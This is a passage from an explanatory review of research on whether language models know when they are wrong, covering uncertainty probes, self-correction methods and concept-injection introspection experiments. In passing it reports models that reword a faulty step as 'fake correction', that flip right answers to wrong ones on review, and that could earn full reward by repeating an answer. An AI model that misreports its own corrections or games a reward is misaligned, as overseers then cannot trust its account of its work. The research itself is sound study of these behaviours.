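where p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. If all the answers agree, H is 0, and with three different birthdays it is log 3, or about 1.1. The method needs no training on the subject in question, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked across several kinds of question. It costs several runs per question, however, and it misses any error that a model makes every time, as with the miscounted legs.

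Researchers can also train a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is wrong. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that such probes detected errors well on the kind of question they had been trained on, but generally failed on other kinds. In some cases the internal activity indicated the right answer while the model consistently gave a wrong one. Repeated sampling would not catch this failure of retrieval.

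All three studies used models that are now old. Argon gave 2 wrong answers in 100 on a test with 42 topics, which suggests that a signal can work across a wide range of subjects. But those questions all ask for short facts, and the instructions remind the model that it may decline to answer. Being able to tell which facts it knows may not help a model catch a mistake like recommending walking to the car wash, because that mistake doesn't come from a missing fact.

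## Can a model find and fix its own mistakes?

A model can often find and fix its own mistakes if the answer is easy to check. Models trained to reason also catch many errors while working out an answer. Asking a model to review a finished answer is less reliable. In 2023, these reviews usually made results worse. In 2026, they helped more often but still changed many right answers to wrong ones on hard questions. Most of the evidence comes from models older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.

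In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer using only its own abilities. With external feedback, it also gets outside information, such as the result of running its code or a person's objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had external feedback when it changed its advice about walking to the car wash, because the user's question pointed to the mistake. A model can revise a finished answer in a second turn, or notice an error halfway through its reasoning and correct it before answering.

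Whether a self-correction method works can depend on outside information. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested Reflexion, a method in which a model writes down what went wrong and tries again. On questions that require combining several facts, the models averaged 80.8% without correction. Reflexion lowered this to 69.5% when the models had no external tools and raised it to 88.0% when they did.

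### When a second look helps

Suppose a model gets a share p of questions right on its first try. When it reviews its answers, it repairs a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share e of the right ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pe

Suppose a model's review corrects 30% of its wrong answers (c = 0.30) and spoils 5% of its right ones (e = 0.05). If half its first answers are right, the review gains 0.15 − 0.025, or 12.5 points. If 90% are right, the same review changes the score by 0.03 − 0.045, a loss of 1.5 points, because there are few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. The change is zero when p, the share of first answers that are right, equals c/(c + e), which is about 86% here. A review helps only if p is below that level.

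Repeating the review doesn't get around this limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that if c and e stay the same, accuracy after t rounds is

L − (1 − c − e)ᵗ(L − p), where L = c/(c + e)

The model that starts at 50% reaches 62.5% after one round and 70.6% after two, while the one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5% and then 87.5%. Both approach 86%. Yang and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the results when eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, reviewed their answers five times.

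### Why the early results looked good

In 2023, several papers reported that models improved by reviewing their own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing. The models therefore never reviewed an answer that was already right, so accuracy couldn't fall. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this help, allowing up to two reviews.

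| Model and test | First answer | Reviews that stop once the answer is right | Reviews without that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5's rise from 75.8% to 89.7% needed hardly any reasoning. Each common-sense question has five options, so a model that dropped every rejected answer and guessed among the rest would correct half its errors in two rounds, raising its score to 87.9%.

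Some of the damage came from the instructions. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that someone who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When then told to find problems with its answer, it said it had made a mistake and switched to a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wordings. With these, GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5% to between 90% and 91% on school maths after two reviews, a difference of at most three questions out of 200. Llama 2 still fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%. This is strong evidence that reviewing made Llama 2's answers worse, but for GPT-4 Turbo the results show only that reviewing didn't help.

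Other early gains from self-correction came from poor first instructions. In one task, a model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but only the review instructions made it clear that every word had to appear. GPT-3.5 used 53.0% of the words at first and 61.1% after self-correction. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, GPT-3.5 used 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

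*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the research up to May 2024 and found the same problems in many papers. It concluded that no major study had shown that prompting alone produces reliable self-correction on general tasks. Prompting did work on a few tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

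According to the survey, the main difficulty was finding the error. Models could usually improve an answer when they had reliable feedback, such as the output of a program, but they were bad at producing that feedback themselves. Researchers had often assumed that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, a difference called the generation-verification gap, but Kamoi and colleagues found this was true only for certain tasks. Training also helped, although many of the successful studies used more than 100,000 examples of feedback, often written by people or stronger models.

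### Training a model to revise

Later in 2024, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a clear gain from self-correction without outside help, using a method they called SCoRe (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections, but it mostly learned to leave its answers unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, because a model can earn the full reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it, without learning to revise.

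SCoRe avoids this in two stages. In the first, training rewards the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model can earn more only by revising well. In the second stage, training rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (second score − first score)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer on the second try scores 1 + 2 = 3, keeping a right answer scores 1, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −2.

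The table shows the results on 500 competition maths problems. The last two columns are c and e, calculated from the published figures.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SCoRe | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the model spoiling fewer right answers. If training had raised only the repair rate, the review would still have lowered accuracy by about 12 points. If training had lowered only the spoiling rate, the review would have raised accuracy by about 2.5 points. Kumar and colleagues report an improvement of 15.6 points, which is the difference between losing 11.2 points in a review before training and gaining 4.4 after it. On a programming test, where they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, accuracy rose from 52.4% on the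 first try to 64.6% on the second.

A fair test also has to compare self-correction with using the same amount of computing to make new attempts. Huang and colleagues had found that three copies of GPT-3.5 debating a problem did worse than a majority vote among the same number of answers (83.0% against 88.2%). SCoRe passes this test. With 32 solutions per problem, voting among independent attempts added 7.4 points, while making 16 attempts, revising each one and then voting added 10.5.

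### Backtracking before the answer

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to check its work without any reward for checking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. For each question it wrote 16 solutions. A program scored each one on whether the final answer was right and the format was correct, and training then used the score relative to the group:

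advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If we ignore the format and four of the 16 solutions are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes everything in the right solutions more likely, including any doubts and second attempts. If solutions that include checks are right more often, the model learns to check.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, the school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions became much longer, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. In one algebra problem it stopped mid-solution, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and started again from the original equation. It is unclear how much of the gain came from such corrections, because the model also learned to explore alternative approaches.

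Researchers can measure this more directly by planting errors. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let each model begin a maths solution, had another model insert a mistake, and then let the first model continue as if it had written everything itself. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5 instead. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then identified the correct multiplier as 1.2 and changed the rate to $12.

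| Model | Accuracy without a planted error | With one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |

Ordinary models evidently had some ability to recover from errors, which may be why reinforcement learning could strengthen it so quickly. But planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. A wrong number that contradicts the question stands out, whereas a model's own mistake usually follows from how it understood the problem. Recovery can also depend on style, as QwQ's score fell to 24.0% when it had to continue a solution another model had begun.

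A model's natural errors often produce no visible contradiction. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) separates corrections that follow an obvious sign of trouble, such as a failed check, from corrections where the model rechecks a step that still looks fine. Reasoning models consistently made the second kind of correction, but ordinary models almost never did.

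A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it has corrected a mistake. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), versions of R1 gave the right final answer to 55–78% of school maths problems while an error planted in their reasoning remained there. They openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. A model can also seem to correct a mistake without doing so. *FoE* (2026) describes "fake correction", in which a model rewords a step but continues with the same faulty logic. This was more common when a model kept producing solutions after its first one, so longer reflection was not always better.

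### Training a model to judge its own answers

If the main difficulty is finding errors, researchers can train models to do that directly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small Qwen2.5 models solve maths problems and then judge whether their own solutions were right. The reward depended only on the judgement. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, because otherwise a model that was usually right could do well by approving everything.

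The researchers compared these models with others they had trained in the usual way, by rewarding correct solutions. The solving score is the average over six maths tests, and the judging score is accuracy at evaluating another model's solutions.

| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
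| 1.5 billion weights | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained to judge became about as good at solving as models trained to solve, although their training never rewarded a right solution. Their reasoning also became shorter, and the 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens as the same model trained to solve. The researchers conclude that training a model to solve does not improve its judgement. The results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but the 7-billion-parameter model's judging improved by 4.4 points when it was trained to solve, only slightly less than the 5.0 points it gained when trained to judge. It is therefore an open question whether much larger models would show the same asymmetry between the two kinds of training.

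Other methods combine the two skills. *FABSVer* (2026) describes the common approach, in which a model solves a problem, is then asked to judge its own solution, and earns a separate reward for each task. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to correct itself while it reasons. The model can write an ordinary step, flag the previous step as wrong, or write a corrected version. It first learns to prefer correct steps, because a model that is bad at both judging and rewriting steps would get misleading feedback on its corrections.

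### Errors that models fix only for other people

A model may fail to correct an error even though it has the knowledge to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same mistake in two places. If a user's message said that 1 + 1 is 3, the model explained that the answer was 2. If the same words appeared at the start of the model's own reply, it simply stopped there. Tsui measured the difference as

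blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error in a user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in users' messages but 28% of errors in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. Fourteen models without reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest commercial model for which Tsui gives a figure, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had little or none.

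The cause seems to be the examples used in post-training. In several popular collections, the typical answer contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction, because people prefer answers without visible mistakes. The typical answer has 30 such words in one collection of text from reasoning models and 170 in another. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples, nearly all unrelated to maths, its blind spot on the three tests shrank by 76%.

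Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3 32B recovered from 4.5% of errors with reasoning off, 79.3% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 89.4% with reasoning on. Every item in these tests contains an error, so the scores measure c but not e.

Only a small share of natural errors can be shown to result from the blind spot. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, though they may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. Still, *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that how often they flagged the same error depended on whether it was labelled as coming from the model itself, a user or a tool.

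For small models, finding the error is only part of the difficulty. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, mainly failed to notice errors as they reasoned. Even when told where the error was, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed small models the right answer. Each model then wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer and used it in a fresh attempt. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. Even this is a generous estimate, because the models retried only the problems they had got wrong and so could not lose any right answers.

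### Tasks where reviewing helps

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test of intrinsic self-correction. Five models had to answer questions, then review and revise their answers without outside help. In one task, SAT, a model has to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find but is simple to check. Another task, BBEH, is a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The table gives p, c and e, calculated from the published results, for SAT and for the BBEH questions without multiple-choice options.

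| Model | SAT: right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | BBEH: right at first | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 6% | 17% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 1% | 38% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 0% | 29% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 1% | 35% | 22% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 100% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 0.5% |

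On SAT, the models corrected at least half their errors and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones, which contradicts any general claim that models can't correct themselves. On BBEH, three of the five models changed about a quarter of their right answers to wrong ones, but accuracy rose for all five. Mistral Large was more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one, but so many of its first answers were wrong that its accuracy still rose from 17.0% to 25.7%.

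A gain after review doesn't prove that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, an increase too small to be statistically significant. At that level of accuracy, many of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, and the review mostly replaced them with new guesses. Stav and colleagues also didn't compare review with a majority vote among fresh attempts, which might have produced some of the gains without any self-correction.

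Ease of checking also seems to matter within BBEH. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how checkable each kind of problem was, and the ratings correlated with the average gain (0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When a task has no clear right answer, a model reviewing its work can make needless changes. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

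### Are stronger models' errors harder to repair?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, argues that stronger models' errors are harder for them to fix. On 500 school maths problems, DeepSeek's chat model was right 94% of the time and repaired 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time and repaired 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku was right 70% of the time and repaired 43 of 148 (29%). Li suggests that weak models make shallow calculation errors, while strong models make deeper errors in logic or in understanding the question.

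This is too little evidence for a general rule. If DeepSeek's true repair rate were 28%, the other two models' combined rate, it would still repair five or fewer of 30 errors about 12% of the time. The models also classified their own errors, and the classifications only partly fit the theory. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 37% of Claude's, yet Claude repaired slightly more.

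The newer results are mixed. On SAT, the more accurate models generally repaired a larger share of their errors. On the BBEH questions in the table, the strongest model repaired the smallest share, but on the multiple-choice part of BBEH it repaired 25%, a larger share than three of the other four models did. SCoRe raised both a model's first-try accuracy and its repair rate.

A strong model might also fix fewer of its errors simply because it fails only on the hardest questions. A better test would compare how often two models fix their answers to questions that both got wrong at first.

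The formula implies that a strong model has less to gain from a review, since the gain can never exceed 1 − p, and that it must spoil a much smaller share of its right answers to benefit. It doesn't imply that stronger models' errors are harder to repair, because p and c are separate quantities. Li did not measure how many right answers the models spoiled. GPT-3.5 made 45 repairs, so it would still improve if it spoiled up to 44 of its 332 right answers. DeepSeek made five repairs, so spoiling five of its 470 right answers would cancel the gain.

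## Can a model observe its own internal states?

Language models can observe their own internal states to a limited extent. When researchers alter the activity inside a model, some models can report that something is unusual. But they often miss the change, and when they notice it, they often get its content wrong. No experiment so far has shown that a model used this ability to catch an ordinary mistake.

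Introspection is a report about one's own internal state that the state itself causes. A model that reviews a finished answer is reading text that another model or a person could also read. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as a researcher's birthday, nothing about the date showed whether it was a guess. Anyone could check the date against other evidence, but to introspect, the model would have to report on the process that produced it, for instance by saying that it had guessed.

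The internal states here are activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for each token. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person feels but others must infer from behaviour or measurements. A model can make true statements about itself without such access. For example, it can estimate the temperature setting that produced its text, but another model that sees the same prompt and text does equally well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same computing power or less.

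### Four requirements

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study of the company's Claude models, sets four requirements for an introspective report.

| Requirement | Meaning | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report is true. | A model claims to know something it doesn't know. |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different report. | A model calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to, without examining anything. |
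| Internality | The model doesn't work out its state by reading its own output. | A model sees strange statements in its earlier replies and concludes that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules. |
| Representation of the state | The model registers the state before putting it into words. | Researchers stimulate the activity for "love" and ask a model for its thoughts. It writes "I am thinking about", a natural way to begin, and the stimulation then supplies "love". |

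The last requirement is the hardest to test, and Lindsey has only indirect evidence for it, which comes from asking the model whether it notices anything unexpected. Activity that represents love could push the model to write "love", but it is less obvious why the same activity would make it write "yes".

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about bread, and record its activations just before it replies.
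2. Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. This leaves a vector, or list of numbers, that roughly represents bread.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model reads the question and replies, add the bread vector to the activations in one layer. On control trials, add nothing.

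The change in step 4 is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activations, v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection. The conversation never mentions bread, so the model can't get the answer from the text. A trial counts as a success only if the reply makes sense, names the right concept, and reports an injection before mentioning the concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. In Opus 4.1, that layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

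The model usually missed weak injections, and strong ones dominated its reply. With "dust" injected at high strength, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the concept affected the reply without the model detecting it, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Other Claude models did worse, and the more capable ones among them weren't consistently better. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms. Models that had only been pre-trained had a detection rate no higher than their false-alarm rate. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

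Telling the model about injections also helped a lot. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual without mentioning them, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested introspection.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3 235B reported an injection 53.9% of the time and named the right concept 13.9% of the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the control trials, of which there were 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

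When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 cases). A model with partial access to the injected concept should instead make related errors, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is, mostly choosing common, concrete and pleasant things.

Even the detection rates overstate the effect, because injections also made Qwen say yes to other questions. At many layers, it was as likely to say yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At a layer where this bias was low, an injection still led it to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such layers, it said yes more often to the question about itself than to any of the others,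 so a genuine effect remains.

### Signals that fade before the answer

A model may also detect an injection internally and still answer no when asked about it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation, then stopped injecting and asked about the injection in the next turn. The model could answer correctly only by using what remained of its earlier activations.

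With no further explanation, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" was now 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

They also translated the activity of intermediate layers into probabilities for the next word. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three. Lederman and Mahowald found similar suppression in the late layers of their larger models.

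Other results count against the idea that the document taught the model how to introspect. Accuracy was higher when the model was given the same document but falsely told that researchers had changed its weights (84%) than when it was given the true description (70%). Accuracy was also 84% when the model was given meaningless filler and then asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient. For Llama 3.3 70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing. Injection also made Qwen up to 26 points more likely to say yes to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so some of the rise to 39.9% may reflect general uncertainty.

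*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) has since traced some of the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Some components promote "no" as the default answer. Others, in earlier layers, respond to unusual activity and suppress the first group, which allows the model to answer yes. Different concepts activate different earlier-layer components, but these suppress a common set of default-no components.

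This circuit was absent before post-training. In the open model OLMo, reliable detection first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Training on good answers alone didn't produce it. But post-training also seems to limit the ability. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

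Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a stricter task. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or at none, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". Three small models found the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

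The researchers found that, in each model, a small group of attention heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position it reported. They could control the two separately. When they combined the first group's activity from a run with an injection at one position with the later heads' activity from a run with an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the later heads' run. Switching off the first group suppressed the report even when the later heads still carried information about the position. The two circuit studies used different methods and models, but both separate detecting a change from describing it.

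### An alarm for anything odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that models detect oddities in general. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which had passed a test like Lindsey's, often labelled these trials as injected thoughts. When asked whether the prompt, the activations or neither had been altered, Llama performed near chance, and Gemma couldn't tell altered prompts from altered activations.

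Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection if the anomaly is internal and actually causes the report. They also used identical text in every condition, so an odd prompt can't explain their results. Lindsey offers a partial answer too, from an experiment that injected an unrelated word into Opus 4.1 while it read a sentence. The model could often name the word when asked for its thoughts and copy the sentence exactly when asked for the text.

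Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that monitors the model's other processing. They point out that every answer a model gives depends on its activations, yet nobody thinks a model is introspecting when it labels a film review as positive. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" should mean, but it also matters in practice. An alarm that responds equally to a strange prompt and to a disturbance in the model's own processing would be of limited help in finding a faulty step of reasoning.

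Information about an injection may also be very easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple probe to identify it from the activations at the end of the prompt. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Early in pre-training, the probe reached 98%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end, the model was right 90% of the time.

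A disturbance leaves traces throughout the network, and a model can learn to report them without broad access to its own reasoning. Rubin and colleagues don't think this rules out introspection, since having information and reporting it are different abilities. Their result also shows that a model can learn to locate a disturbance without post-training, even if it needs post-training to answer reliably whether one occurred.

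### Does a model know itself better than a near-twin does?

Injection is artificial, so other researchers have tested whether models have privileged access to their normal behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same information about that behaviour.

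Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that the two models might simply be different kinds of predictor. They measured how strongly each of 21 open models preferred one sentence to another in two ways. The direct measure was

log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. For the other measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its spoken judgements should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. They didn't. The more alike two models were, the better one's judgements matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model gave no clear extra advantage.

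The models mostly picked the grammatical sentence by either method, so they could do the task. They apparently answered the question from general knowledge of English, without using the probabilities they would use in writing.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Masked by Consensus* that comparisons between models can hide privileged information. They trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a question correctly. Probes trained on another model's activations usually did about as well. But the models were both right or both wrong on roughly three-quarters or more of the questions, so predicting one's success largely predicted the other's. When only one was right, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics.

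This only partly answers Song and colleagues, because it concerns correctness instead of grammar and uses a probe to read the activations instead of having the model report on them. It still suggests that models have some private information about which facts they can recall. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, judges the overall evidence on privileged access to be mixed.

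### Reports that bypass the state

A model's report of its internal state can be accurate, and change whenever the state changes, without being caused by it. Suppose researchers train a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have taught it the behaviour and the description separately. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a November 2025 post, calls this causal bypassing. A description learned this way may be wrong in a new situation where the model behaves differently.

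The post originally exempted Lindsey's yes-or-no question, on the grounds that a vector for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of being injected. A commenter disagreed, giving the example of a playwright who has bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" into a play. In a scene where a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks what he feels, the playwright has the patient say yes, he sees an aardvark. The "yes" is there only to introduce the aardvark. Likewise, an injection of "ocean" might make a model inclined to talk about the ocean, and claiming to detect a thought lets it do so.

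Lindsey tested this by telling the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could talk about the ocean whether or not it reported a detection. Opus 4.1's detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* used a stricter prompt, which rewarded detection but penalised any mention of a concept, and the models still detected some injections without false alarms. These results make the aardvark explanation less likely, though they can't exclude every indirect route.

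In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the difference inside the network. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights for qualities like noise and price. The researchers showed the model only which choices were right and never trained it to state the weights. They then compared the weights it reported with those that best explained its choices. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

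| Stage of training | Choices match the hidden weights | Reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose. Atkinson and colleagues used these two stages to build 32 pairs of models, in which one model reported accurately how it chose and the other did not. They then measured which internal components mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The overlap between the two sets of components averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. This difference fits the idea that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices, since a separately learned description should show little overlap. But 0.34 is far from complete overlap, and the experiment covers one narrow kind of preference.

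Training on explanations may also help. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that models trained to explain the predictions of similar models often described their own current behaviour more faithfully than the behaviour of the models they were trained to explain. This happened only while the explanations stayed close enough to the model's own behaviour.

### People also invent explanations

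In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. In other experiments, people failed something close to the near-twin test, because their explanations of their own behaviour were much the same as the guesses of outsiders.

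Lederman and Mahowald see a parallel with their models, which detect that something is unusual and then make up the content. Lindsey produced a similar effect in Claude. He asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in "bread" as its reply. Claude usually called the reply an accident when asked whether it had meant to say that. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into Claude's activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it.

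People are fairly poor at explaining their own choices, so a model that invents a reason for an answer isn't doing anything unusual. But people can report hunger or pain much more reliably than Opus 4.1 reported injected concepts, so people and models aren't equal at introspection in general. The injection experiments have no human baseline.

### Catching an ordinary mistake

The bread experiment is evidence that a model can use its earlier activations without being asked to introspect. Injecting an unrelated word, or injecting "bread" only after the reply, didn't have the same effect, so Claude was apparently comparing the word in its reply with what it had been about to say. But someone else had supplied that word, whereas a model's own mistake normally matches what it was about to say. A model making the same comparison would therefore tend to accept its own mistake.

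*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the closest result on real errors. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was right, and then answered again. The researchers examined its activations at the line break right after its first answer, before the model processed the request to check that answer.

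A probe on those activations predicted which errors the model would flag. Given one error that Gemma flagged and one that it accepted, the probe could tell which was which about 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the best prediction from Gemma's stated confidence and other outward signs. The activations also weakly predicted which revised answers would be correct (61%, where guessing gives 50%), while the outward signs did no better than guessing. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at the line break recovered some of the model's ability to detect errors. The signal therefore seems to influence the model's judgement as well as predict it.

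In practice the benefit was modest. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, and Gemma still approved 68% of its wrong answers.

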